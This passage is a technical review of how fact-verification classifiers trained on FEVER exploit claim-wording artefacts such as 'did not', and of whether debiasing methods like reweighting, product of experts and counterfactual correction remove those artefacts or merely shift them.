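# Do debiasing methods for text classifiers remove dataset artefacts or only shift them? Evidence from fact-verification models

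## How a fact-verification dataset gives away its answers

A text classifier is a program that reads a piece of text and gives it a label, such as spam or not spam. It learns from examples that people have already labelled, and training strengthens whatever helps to predict those labels, including patterns that have nothing to do with the task. Such a pattern is a dataset artefact: a regularity between inputs and labels that comes from how somebody built the dataset and not from the task. The feature of the input that betrays the label, for instance the words "did not", is a cue. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training or the prediction step that aims to stop a classifier from relying on artefacts. (Social bias, the unfair treatment of groups of people, is a different subject, although papers use the same word for both.)

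Debiased classifiers often score better on tests where the old cue no longer helps, but researchers disagree about whether the classifiers have stopped using artefacts or switched from one artefact to another. Since 2019, they have debated this largely using fact verification, a task in which a classifier receives a claim and some evidence and must decide how the two relate.

### The task and the dataset

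*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) gives a typical example, the claim "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books." The evidence, a sentence from Wikipedia, describes Rogue as a superhero in American comic books published by Marvel, so the correct label is REFUTES. If the evidence had called the comics Canadian, the label would be SUPPORTS, and if it had mentioned only Rogue's superpowers, the label would be NOT ENOUGH INFO. The label depends on both the claim and the evidence, so someone who sees only the claim should not be able to work it out. This makes the task useful for studying artefacts, because an experimenter can withhold the evidence and measure how accurate a model still is.

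The example comes from FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the dataset that most of this work uses. It contains 185,445 claims, which a team of 50 trained native speakers of US English wrote and labelled in two stages. Accounts of dataset artefacts usually involve anonymous crowd workers instead.

In the writing stage, an annotator saw one sentence, chosen at random from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, together with the opening sentences of the pages it linked to. The annotator wrote short claims, each containing a single fact, and then altered them. Thorne and colleagues call these alterations mutations and list six kinds: rephrasing the claim, negating it, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making it more specific, and making it more general. For example, the guidelines change "Barack Obama toured the UK" to "Obama has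 never been to the UK before" by negation and to "Barack Obama visited France" by similar substitution. The guidelines recommended spending up to about a minute on each claim.

In the labelling stage, annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia, knowing which page it came from but not which sentence. They marked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. If nothing in Wikipedia did either, they chose NOT ENOUGH INFO and marked no evidence.

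This procedure makes artefacts likely. A claim that an annotator merely rephrased from Wikipedia will usually be supported, whereas a refuted claim will usually be one that somebody altered to make it false, and people who have to produce falsehoods quickly tend to rely on a few habits. Thorne and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage the habit by highlighting any alteration that contained the word.

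### What the claim alone gives away

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a claim-only classifier, which sees the claim but not the evidence. They used BERT, a language model pretrained on text that includes Wikipedia. The classifier chose the right label for 61.7% of the claims in FEVER's development set, the labelled examples held back from training. The three labels are equally common in that set, so always choosing the same one would score 33.3%.

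Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) had already found similar artefacts in natural language inference, the closely related task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple model given only the second sentence could correctly label about 67% of one large dataset, SNLI, and 53% of another, MultiNLI.

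How much does the evidence add? Schuster and colleagues set their 61.7% beside the 69.7% of NSMN, the leading system in a public competition on FEVER, which did see evidence. A gap of eight points is startling, but the comparison probably flatters the claim-only model. The same table credits FEVER's original baseline with 52.1%, and Thorne and colleagues report that figure for a system that had to search Wikipedia for its own evidence. Given the right sentences, their classifier scored 80.8%. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, offer a cleaner comparison using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which they trained once on claims alone and once on claims with evidence sentences:

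| Labels | Claim only | Claim and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| SUPPORTS and REFUTES only | 79.1% | 92.2% |

The evidence sentence does matter to these models, but the extra accuracy may not all come from verification, because the evidence has artefacts too. Claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO came with no evidence, so anyone who trains a classifier has to supply some. When Thorne and colleagues used random Wikipedia sentences, their classifier reached 88.0% in a test that used the annotators' evidence, compared with 80.8% when they used a sentence from a page related to the claim. In the full system, which had to find correct evidence as well as the label, random sentences gave the lower score, 23.5% compared with 32.6%. The classifier trained on random sentences had apparently learned to spot irrelevant evidence, which is easier than judging that relevant evidence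 is insufficient.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a model on FEVER with the same placeholder as the evidence for every NOT ENOUGH INFO claim. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, was 1.000 for that label when the test also used placeholders and 0.000 when it used related but insufficient sentences. The placeholder is a deliberately extreme case, but it shows that an artefact can be in the evidence rather than in the wording of the claim.

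### Knowledge or phrasing

A claim-only score above chance could reflect outside knowledge rather than a flaw in the dataset. A model pretrained on Wikipedia may already encode the fact that Tim Roth is English. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained InferSent, a smaller sentence classifier without BERT's pretraining, on the claims twice. One version started from GloVe vectors, numerical representations of words that carry some knowledge from the large body of text behind them, and scored 57.3%. The other started from random numbers and scored 54.1%. Outside knowledge therefore added about three points, and the version without it still scored nearly 21 points above the baseline. Memorised facts about particular people are unlikely to explain the rest, because Thorne and colleagues kept all claims from any one Wikipedia page in the same split of the data.

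Schuster and colleagues present their conclusion as a conjecture, which seems right. BERT beat the better InferSent model by a further 4.4 points, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from BERT's stored knowledge and how much from its better use of cues in the phrasing. More recently, *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that large language models beat chance from the claim alone on three other fact-checking datasets, and attributes this to their stored knowledge. For models like these, a high claim-only score is not good evidence of an artefact by itself.

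For FEVER there is direct evidence in the wording. Schuster and colleagues ranked every two-word phrase in the claims by local mutual information, a measure of how strongly and how often a phrase goes with a label. For a phrase $w$ and a label $l$,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here $p(l\mid w)$ is the share of the phrase's occurrences that fall in claims with that label, and $p(l)$ is the label's overall share. If the phrase carries no information about the label, the two are equal and the logarithm is zero. The factor $p(w,l)$ is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are this phrase in claims with that label. It keeps the LMI of rare phrases low. For example, a phrase that appears only once, in a refuted claim, has a $p(l\mid w)$ of 1 but an LMI close to zero.

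"Did not" tops the list for REFUTES, with an LMI of 1,478 millionths in the training set. There, 83% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of the claims are refuted. "Refused to" is a slightly more reliable cue, at 87%, but it is rarer, so its LMI is only 638 millionths. The LMI formula implies that "did not" appears in refuted claims about 2.4 times as often as "refused to". Both cues also hold in the development set, where the shares rise to 90% and 97%, partly because a larger proportion of the claims there, a third, are refuted.

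Seven of the ten highest-ranked phrases, including "yet to", "failed to" and "unable to", do not contain "not". The redesigned interface may have led annotators who had learned to avoid that word to settle on a few substitutes. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have compared claims from before and after the change. If it is right, the first attempt to debias FEVER shifted the cue from "not" to other phrases before the dataset was finished.

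Two-word phrases explain only part of BERT's accuracy. Schuster and colleagues took the 1,000 top-ranked phrases for each label and estimated that these could reveal the labels of 34.3% of the refuted claims in the development set, 32.8% of the supported ones and 16.2% of the rest. A classifier that got exactly those claims right and guessed at random on all others would score about 52%, roughly ten points below BERT.

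A dataset that leaks its labels badly can look nearly clean when tested with cruder features. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six surface features of each claim, including its length, hedging and number of negation words. The classifier scored 54.8% on SUPPORTS and REFUTES, whereas RoBERTa had reached 79.1% from the same kind of input. Their list of negation words includes "not" and "never" but omits "refused" and "failed".

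The claim-only test has since become routine. *HoVer* (2020), a dataset whose claims need evidence from several Wikipedia articles, kept only some of its negated claims because of the FEVER finding, selecting them so that 60% had no explicit negation word. The problem persists elsewhere. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on ClimateCheck, a collection of climate claims from social media. A claim-only model was the most accurate, at 61.8%, ahead of systems that retrieved evidence. Poor retrieval accounts for some of this, but Usmanova and colleagues also suspect strong correlations between claim text and label.

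### Four pairs from one

If the development set has the same artefacts as the training set, a good score on it cannot show that a model uses the evidence. Schuster and colleagues therefore built a test set where a model cannot predict the label from the claim alone. Their method turns one FEVER claim-evidence pair into four.

The claim "Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life" is paired with evidence that Williams belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles, so the label is REFUTES. A second pair has the same label but the opposite facts. Its claim is "Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California when he was 15 years old," and its evidence is that Williams was born in Havana and never left the country. Swapping the evidence between the two claims produces two SUPPORTS pairs, although the second claim is supported a little loosely because the sentence about the gang doesn't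 include his age.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in Cuba | Los Angeles gang | REFUTES |
| Moved to California | Never left Cuba | REFUTES |
| Stayed in Cuba | Never left Cuba | SUPPORTS |
| Moved to California | Los Angeles gang | SUPPORTS |

Each claim now occurs once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. Any phrase in a claim or in the evidence therefore appears with SUPPORTS exactly half the time. A model given only the claim can do no better than chance across the four pairs.

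The resulting Symmetric set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals that Schuster and colleagues chose from cases NSMN classified correctly. It leaves out the NOT ENOUGH INFO class. Two people relabelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so the sentences mostly mean what they should, though some are odd.

Models trained on FEVER did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on the SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims of the development set to 58.7%. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM, an older neural network for comparing sentences, fell from 80.8% to 55.9%.

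In the results table, these figures are accuracies on the generated pairs, but in the paper's introduction they are accuracies on the whole Symmetric set. Thorne and Vlachos later measured 74.8% for BERT without debiasing on a released version of the set, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. The drop may also be partly due to the invented evidence, which contradicts what a model learned from pretraining on Wikipedia. Still, drops of 23 to 28 points make it unlikely that these models had mainly been checking claims against evidence.

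### What it would mean to remove an artefact

Removing the "did not" artefact from a FEVER classifier could mean changing the training data, the model's predictions or its internal representations, and changing one of these does not guarantee a change in the others.

In the data, removing the artefact means that "did not" no longer correlates with any label. Schuster and colleagues came close to this by giving some training claims more weight than others. REFUTES then accounted for 35% of the weighted occurrences of "did not", down from 83% and close to an even split among the three labels.

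A cue has been removed from a model's predictions when the model no longer relies on it. Reliance is how much the predictions change when the cue changes and everything else stays fixed. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an invariance test for this, which alters something that should be irrelevant to the label and checks whether the output changes.

Negation is hard to test by deletion. Removing "did not" from a claim without changing the evidence will often flip the correct label, so a sound model should change its answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates cues that have no bearing on the true label from cues that partly determine it, and argues that the latter are more common in language tasks. For FEVER, a fair test has to preserve the claim's meaning, for instance by replacing "did not visit Athens" with "stayed away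 from Athens". A model free of the artefact still uses the negation to interpret the claim, but doesn't predict REFUTES from the phrase alone.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy example to show that a feature's correlation with the label does not establish whether the feature is relevant to it. The example consists of restaurant reviews, each made up of a dish, a verb and an adjective. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, the dish predicts whether a review is positive, even though swapping the dishes would not change the sentiment of the sentence. If the positive reviews are split equally between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and the negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious", neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, yet changing either one reverses it.

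Eisenstein's point is about true labels, and a trained model's predictions can relate to individual words differently. The model may predict the label from a combination of words even when no single word is informative. It may also, at least in principle, learn to ignore a phrase that appears more often with one label if the evidence predicts the label better.

A cue has been removed from a model's representations when the lists of numbers into which the model converts its input no longer encode it. Researchers usually measure this by extractability, which is how easily a simple classifier can detect the cue from those numbers. They freeze the model, record its representation of each claim, and train a small classifier to predict whether the claim contained "did not". High extractability does not prove that the model relies on the cue, since any model that handles negation properly has to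 represent it. The model may also encode the cue in a form that a simple classifier misses, so low extractability does not prove removal.

A debiasing method fully removes an artefact if the model relies on it less and no other artefact takes its place. It shifts the artefact if the model relies less on one cue but more on another artefact, or on the reverse of the same cue. For example, a FEVER model might stop linking "did not" to REFUTES but rely more on "at least one", since 90% of the training occurrences of "least one" are in supported claims. It might instead rely on patterns in how the missing evidence sentences for NOT ENOUGH INFO claims were filled in. Or it might overcorrect and link "did not" to SUPPORTS, in which case the phrase would affect its answers as much as before, but in the opposite direction. Anyone who measured only the link between "did not" and REFUTES would count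 all three as successes.

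## The view that discounting a known cue makes models use the evidence

A FEVER classifier comes to rely on "did not" because the phrase lowers its error during training. The phrase alone is enough to classify most claims that contain it, so using the evidence reduces the error only slightly, and training does little to strengthen that use. The earliest debiasing methods for fact verification are based on this explanation. They leave the dataset as it is and change the training or the prediction step so that the model gains little from answers that a cue such as "did not" could have supplied. The model still gains from claims on which the cue is useless or misleading, and it needs the evidence to get those right.

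Part of the appeal is practical. Schuster and colleagues thought a symmetric dataset large enough for training would be too expensive to write, whereas these methods need only a set of weights or a second, usually smaller model. But there is also a reason to expect them to work. Let $c$ be the cue and $r$ the relation between claim and evidence, and suppose that the two are independent given the label $y$. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of the label into two factors:

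$$p(y\mid c,r)\;\propto\;p(y\mid c)\cdot p(r\mid y)$$

The factor $p(y\mid c)$ represents the information the cue gives about the label, and $p(r\mid y)$ represents what the evidence adds. If a separate model supplies $p(y\mid c)$ during training, the main model can fit the data by learning only $p(r\mid y)$. The experimenter then discards the separate model, and the main model should classify claims by the evidence.

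The argument depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is doubtful for negation because "did not" also helps determine how the claim relates to the evidence. The argument also requires $r$ to contain only that relation, but in practice the main model learns from whatever the separate model misses, which may include other artefacts.

### Reweighting and products of experts

Schuster and colleagues gave each training example $i$ an extra weight $\alpha_i$, on top of the normal weight of 1. For a phrase $w$ and a label $l$, they computed the share of the phrase's weighted occurrences that have that label:

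$$b(w,l)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,w\in x_i,\;y_i=l}(1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i:\,w\in x_i}(1+\alpha_i)}$$

They then chose the extra weights, before any training, by minimising

$$\sum_{w}\max_{l}\,b(w,l)+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2$$

The first term is smallest when every phrase occurs equally often with each label. The second term, scaled by a constant $\lambda$, keeps the extra weights $\alpha_i$ from growing too large. Training multiplies the loss on each example, which measures the model's error, by $1+\alpha_i$.

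Since no example's weight can fall below 1, the method works by giving more weight to examples that go against the cue. Of every 100 training claims with "did not", about 83 are refuted. If those 83 kept their normal weight, the other 17 would each need about nine times the normal weight to bring the refuted share down to the 35% that Schuster and colleagues reached. With reweighting, BERT's accuracy on the generated Symmetric pairs rose by 3.3 points to 61.6%, and ESIM's by 3.4 points to 59.3%. On the SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims of the development set, accuracy fell by 1.6 points for BERT and 4.8 for ESIM.

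Weights of this kind can only discount phrases that somebody can list and count, and phrases explain only part of what a claim gives away. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, replaced the list with a bias model that sees only the claim, and which can therefore learn any feature of the claim that betrays the label. Their more successful method, product of experts, multiplies the bias model's probabilities $p_B$ by the main model's probabilities $p_M$ and trains the main model on the error of the combination:

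$$p_C(k)=\frac{p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}{\sum_j p_B(j)\,p_M(j)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PoE}}=-\log p_C(y)$$

The combination has the same form as the Bayes factorisation above, with the bias model's output in place of $p(y\mid c)$. Only the main model makes predictions after training.

Suppose a claim contains "did not". The bias model gives REFUTES a probability of 0.90 and each other label 0.05, while the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label a third. Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to one. Because the main model's probabilities are all equal, the combined prediction is the same as the bias model's. How strongly the example pushes up the correct label's logit, the raw score computed before conversion to probabilities, depends on the gradient, which is one minus the correct label's probability. In ordinary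 training that is 1 − 0.33, or 0.67, whatever the correct label is. Under product of experts it is 0.10 if the correct label is REFUTES and 0.95 if it is SUPPORTS.

The two methods also differ in how they treat the wrong labels. If SUPPORTS is correct, ordinary training pushes the other two logits down equally, by 0.33 each. Product of experts pushes REFUTES down by 0.90 and NOT ENOUGH INFO by only 0.05, so the correction falls almost entirely on the label that the cue favours. The correction also persists, because the main model has to favour SUPPORTS over REFUTES by 18 to 1 before the combined prediction ties them. If the bias model exaggerates the strength of the cue, the same pressure can teach the main model to associate "did not" with the other labels, which would shift the artefact rather than remove it.

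Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also proposed debiased focal loss, which uses the bias model only to set how much each example counts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFL}}=-\bigl(1-p_B(y)\bigr)^{\gamma}\log p_M(y)$$

Setting the focusing parameter $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary training. All the experiments used $\gamma=2$. In the same example, this gives the loss a weight of $(1-0.90)^2=0.01$ if the label is REFUTES and $(1-0.05)^2\approx0.90$ if it is SUPPORTS.

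| Correct label | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, product of experts | Loss weight, debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTES | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| SUPPORTS | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

During training, debiased focal loss gives almost no weight to the examples that the bias model classifies easily, while product of experts still gives them a little. On the Symmetric set, BERT scored 56.49% with ordinary training, 64.02% with debiased focal loss and 66.25% with product of experts.

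One alternative is to erase from the model's representations whatever lets a claim-only model succeed. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argue against this because those features may carry information that the task needs, as negation does. They point out that an earlier attempt at erasure in natural language inference lowered accuracy even on the hard part of SNLI, where the artefacts should help least. Discounting still lets the main model use the claim's words, but only for what the bias model cannot do. It can also handle several known cues by multiplying in a separate bias model for each.

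### Lowering confidence instead of weight

If the bias model is right about most of the training set, discounting its easy examples leaves the main model with much less to learn from. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tried to avoid this waste with a method they call confidence regularisation. They first train a teacher, a copy of the main model, in the ordinary way. For each example they take $\beta$, the probability that a bias model gives the correct label, and use it to flatten the teacher's probabilities $\hat p$:

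$$S(\hat p,\beta)_j=\frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

The main model then learns to reproduce the flattened probabilities instead of the original labels. The teacher's prediction barely changes when $\beta$ is close to 0, and all labels become almost equally likely as $\beta$ approaches 1.

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.02. If the "did not" claim is labelled REFUTES, $\beta$ is 0.90, and the main model's target becomes 0.42 for REFUTES and 0.29 for each other label. If the claim is labelled SUPPORTS, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the target for SUPPORTS is 0.95. The easy REFUTES example still trains the model to favour the correct label, but with much less confidence.

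Averaged over five runs, BERT trained this way scored 86.4% on the FEVER development set, compared with 85.8% for ordinary training. On version 1 of the Symmetric set, its score rose from 57.9% to 60.5%. Product of experts reached 61.7% on the same test but fell to 83.3% on the development set.

### Cues that nobody has named

All these bias models depend on knowing in advance that the bias is in the claim. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*. They trained a weak learner, a network too small to learn the task well, on the complete input and used it as the bias model in a product of experts. Their weak learner was TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. They assumed that such a model would learn the easy regularities first and that many of these are artefacts.

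To see what the weak learner had picked up, Sanh and colleagues inspected 1,000 MultiNLI training examples on which it was confident and wrong. In 46% of them it had predicted a contradiction, and nearly all of those had a negation word in the second sentence. In 51% it had predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and in most of those the two sentences shared at least five words. Researchers had already documented both cues by hand, and the weak learner learned them without help.

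They also planted a cue of their own by putting a digit in front of the second sentence in 20,000 training examples. They varied the probability that the digit matched the label in training and made it random in the test data. When it matched in at least 60% of training examples, a model trained with product of experts lost less accuracy than one trained normally. This is cleaner evidence than any result on FEVER because the digit has no bearing on meaning, so any use of it is improper. The protection weakened as the match approached 100%, since hardly any examples remained from which the model could learn that the digit was sometimes wrong.

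On FEVER, product of experts with the weak learner raised BERT from 55.13% to 59.95% on the Symmetric set and lowered it from 85.61% to 81.97% on the development set. Adding back some of the ordinary loss raised the development score to 85.29% but lowered the Symmetric score to 57.86%. The weak learner must also stay weak, because if it can solve the task, the main model has little left to learn.

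Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, found a reason why weak learners may not be biased enough. A model choosing among several labels learned the cues more slowly, and the proper task sooner, than models that each made a yes-or-no decision about one label. The researchers therefore inserted one yes-or-no model per label between the weak learner and the main model. On FEVER, the resulting model scored 85.6% on the development set, the same as ordinary BERT, and 68.1% on the Symmetric set, up from 63.1%.

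### What the gains cost on ordinary data

A fairer comparison than any across papers comes from Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, who trained three of these methods with one shared bias model, a TinyBERT weak learner:

| Method | FEVER development set | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 87.06% | 56.53% | 63.84% |
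| Reweighting | 83.45% | 61.56% | 67.33% |
| Product of experts | 82.23% | 62.19% | 67.36% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.31% | 59.69% | 64.75% |

Every method improved on both versions of the Symmetric set but lost accuracy in distribution. The methods that gained more on version 1 also lost more in distribution. Product of experts gained 5.7 points on version 1 and lost 4.8 on the development set, while confidence regularisation gained 3.2 and lost 1.8. The difference between reweighting and product of experts is too small to matter, because scores on version 1 varied by more than a point between runs.

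Schuster and colleagues argued that part of the original accuracy came from cues that the development set shares with the training set, so a model that stops exploiting them should score lower there. On this account, the loss is a sign that debiasing worked. An experiment by Utama and colleagues on MultiNLI fits this explanation well. When they put the bias model back into a model debiased with product of experts at prediction time, it restored roughly the accuracy that had been lost on the ordinary data, bringing the model back to BERT's level. The gains disappeared on HANS, a test set on which counting shared words leads to wrong answers.

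The reply has a weakness. On a refuted claim with "did not", the evidence also points to REFUTES. A model that had replaced the cue with the evidence would still get that claim right, so it is not obvious why it should lose accuracy. Utama and colleagues hold debiased models to this standard and ask whether the methods improve understanding or simply bias the model in another direction. They attribute the loss to product of experts providing so little training on the easy examples that it effectively shrinks the training set.

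Their results on paraphrases show that much of an apparent gain can come from the model simply giving one answer less often. The task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and in the test set, PAWS, even questions with different meanings share most of their words. Ordinary BERT called nearly every pair a paraphrase, so it was right on 96.9% of the true paraphrases but only 9.8% of the others. With product of experts, these figures were 71.0% and 49.9%. Accuracy rose by 40 points on the non-paraphrases but fell by 26 on the paraphrases, so the average of the two rose only from 53.4% to 60.5%. The model did get better at telling the pairs apart, but by much less than the 40-point gain suggests.

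For FEVER, the reply looks partly right. If all the lost accuracy had come from the cue, the drop should depend on how much a method reduces the cue's influence, not on how it does so. But when Utama and colleagues tested Schuster and colleagues' original weights, which boost the exceptions and leave the easy examples alone, BERT gained 3.8 points on version 1 of the Symmetric set and lost only 0.3 on the development set. The reweighting that Lyu and colleagues tested multiplies each example's training loss by $1-p_B(y)$, which nearly deletes the easy examples. It gained 5.0 points and lost 3.6. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from wasted examples. The product-of-experts results don't settle this, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a development score of 86.46%, slightly above ordinary BERT, while Sanh and colleagues quote the same score as 84.46%.

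### Keeping every example at full weight

Two methods from 2025 avoid discarding examples. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, penalise the model directly for depending on a few words. They first use a normally trained model to find the three tokens (words or pieces of words) that contribute most to the correct answer in each example. Then they mask those tokens and compare the new model's predictions with and without the mask:

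$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\mathrm{masked}},\,p_{\mathrm{original}})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The penalty roughly measures how much the model relies on the suspected cue, since it grows with how much the prediction changes when the cue is removed. But it also discourages the changes in prediction that a sound model should make when a claim loses its negation.

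The results suggest that this is a real problem. When Li and colleagues masked the tokens in every example, accuracy on version 1 of the Symmetric set was 55.1%, the same as for ordinary BERT. Soft masking, which masks an example's tokens more often when a small classifier can predict the label from them with high confidence, raised this to 59.2%. It also scored 86.4% on the development set, compared with BERT's 85.6%. The small classifier reached 95.68% accuracy on FEVER from three tokens per example, but this is weaker evidence of severe shortcuts than it seems, because the procedure had picked those tokens for their contribution to the correct label. Li and colleagues also accept that a model may rely on other shortcuts once training has reduced the known ones.

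Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, dilute the cue instead of penalising its use. A weak learner divides the training set into majority examples, which it classifies correctly, and minority examples, which it gets wrong. Whenever a majority example $x_i$ comes up in training, the method picks a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label and mixes their internal representations:

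$$z_i=(1-\lambda)\,f(x_i)+\lambda\,f(x_j)$$

The mixing proportion $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the original example always makes up at least half of the mixture. A refuted claim with "did not" may be mixed with a refuted claim that has no negation. The mixed example is still labelled REFUTES and keeps its full weight in training, but the signal from "did not" is weaker, so the classifier learns more from what the two claims have in common.

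On FEVER, the method of Korakakis and colleagues raised BERT's out-of-distribution accuracy from 55.9% to 68.7% and lowered its development score from 88.4% to 87.8%. In the same comparison, product of experts reached 61.9% out of distribution and 86.5% in distribution, and confidence regularisation reached 62.4% and 87.1%. Larger models also gained, with a three-billion-parameter version of the language model T5 rising from 72.4% to 79.7% on the Symmetric set. A gain of nearly 13 points with a loss of only 0.6 is the best result for the optimistic view so far, and it suggests that the heavy losses of the earlier methods are avoidable. However, Korakakis and colleagues measured only accuracy on FEVER, and their method mixes in whatever features the minority examples have, which need not all concern the evidence.

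### Correcting the prediction

The remaining methods leave the main model's training alone and intervene when it makes a prediction. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, train one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone. Their method, CLEVER, subtracts the output of the claim-only model, $O_c$, from the output of the full model, $O_{c,e}$:

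$$O_u=O_{c,e}-O_c$$

In one example, about the electric chair, the claim and the evidence list the same US states, except that one has Idaho where the other has Virginia, so the correct label is REFUTES. The claim-only model gives SUPPORTS a probability of 0.98, apparently because of the word "is". The full model also ranks SUPPORTS first, but with a probability of only 0.89. After subtraction and conversion back to probabilities, REFUTES ranks first, at 0.54.

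Xu and colleagues argue that CLEVER is safer than product of experts because a faulty bias model cannot distort the main model's training. With training and test data limited to SUPPORTS and REFUTES, CLEVER scored 84.73% on 717 Symmetric pairs, compared with 76.43% for product of experts and 72.08% for ordinary BERT. These scores are not comparable with those from models with three labels. The claim-only model's output cannot separate the two labels on the Symmetric set, so CLEVER can separate them only through the full model's response to the evidence.

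With two labels, the formula makes CLEVER choose whichever label is more probable in the full model than in the claim-only model, however small the difference. This corrected the prediction in the electric chair example, but it would also reject a true claim if the claim-only model gave it a 0.98 probability of being true and the full model gave it 0.97. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related failure, in which a claim has no obvious cue and the subtraction removes useful information.

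The rule also favours CLEVER on another of the paper's tests, the Hard set, which contains FEVER development examples that a model cannot classify correctly from the claim alone. If the claim-only model gives the correct label a probability below 0.5 and the full model gives it one above 0.5, the subtraction always keeps the right answer. As long as the same claim-only model selected the examples, CLEVER cannot score lower on this set than the model it corrects, so its rise from 78.05% to 90.17% is less impressive than it looks. The main results leave out the ordinary development set, where mistaken reversals should do the most damage.

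Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit the cue instead of subtracting its effect. An auxiliary model rewrites the input $x$ once for each value $s$ that the cue can take and leaves everything else alone. The method then averages the main model's predictions $M$ over the rewritten versions $\tau(x,s)$, with weights $w_s$:

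$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,M\bigl(\tau(x,s)\bigr)$$

If the rewriting is perfect and the weights do not depend on the cue, the result is the same whatever value the cue had in the original text. Reliance on that cue is then zero by construction, which none of the training methods can guarantee.

To analyse which weights are best, Matton and colleagues assume, as in the Bayes argument above, that the cue and the relevant content are independent given the label. The model's log-odds for an edited text are then the log-odds given the relevant content alone, plus a constant that depends only on the cue. Because this constant is the same for every text with the same cue value, averaging with fixed weights ranks the texts in the same order as the best possible predictor that ignores the cue. The individual probabilities may still be too high or too low.

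They tested the method on six large language models and two tasks, neither of them fact verification. In one task, a model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, it told lawyers from paralegals by their biographies, and the cue was gender. They trained the models on data with a strong link between cue and label, then reversed the link in the test data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. When training covered the input text as well as the label, the method raised the average AUROC from 0.062 to 0.725 on mathematics and from 0.271 to 0.930 on occupations. Editing at prediction time therefore did about as well as balancing the training data, which gave 0.688 and 0.938.

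Both cues are easy to edit because an editor can change the opinion that follows a solution without changing the solution. On FEVER, by contrast, an editor would have to add or remove "did not" without changing the claim's meaning. Rephrasing can often remove it, but "Tim Roth is an English actor" has no natural paraphrase that contains "did not".

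## The view that the training data has to change

An editor can change the evidence rather than reword the claim. If the evidence for "Tim Roth is an English actor" becomes a sentence describing Roth as Australian, the claim's label changes from SUPPORTS to REFUTES. Several research groups add pairs like this to the training data. They argue that reweighting and product of experts can only change how much the existing examples count, and that FEVER has too few examples of the right kind.

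FEVER gives each claim one label, so a model that ignores the evidence can still label a training claim correctly by linking its wording to that label. Discounting gives such examples less weight in training, but the model still has to learn from claims whose wording suggests the wrong label, and these may be scarce.

Now suppose that the training set contains the same claim twice, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. A model that looks only at the claim has to give SUPPORTS the same probability $q$ both times, so its average loss on the two examples is

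$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log q-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-q)\;\ge\;\log 2\approx 0.69$$

The loss is lowest when $q$ is one half, and the model can only get the loss below 0.69 by using the evidence. This holds for any cue in the claim, including ones nobody has noticed. It does not hold for cues in the evidence or in how the claim and evidence match, such as the number of words they share.

### Pairs from Wikipedia's edit history

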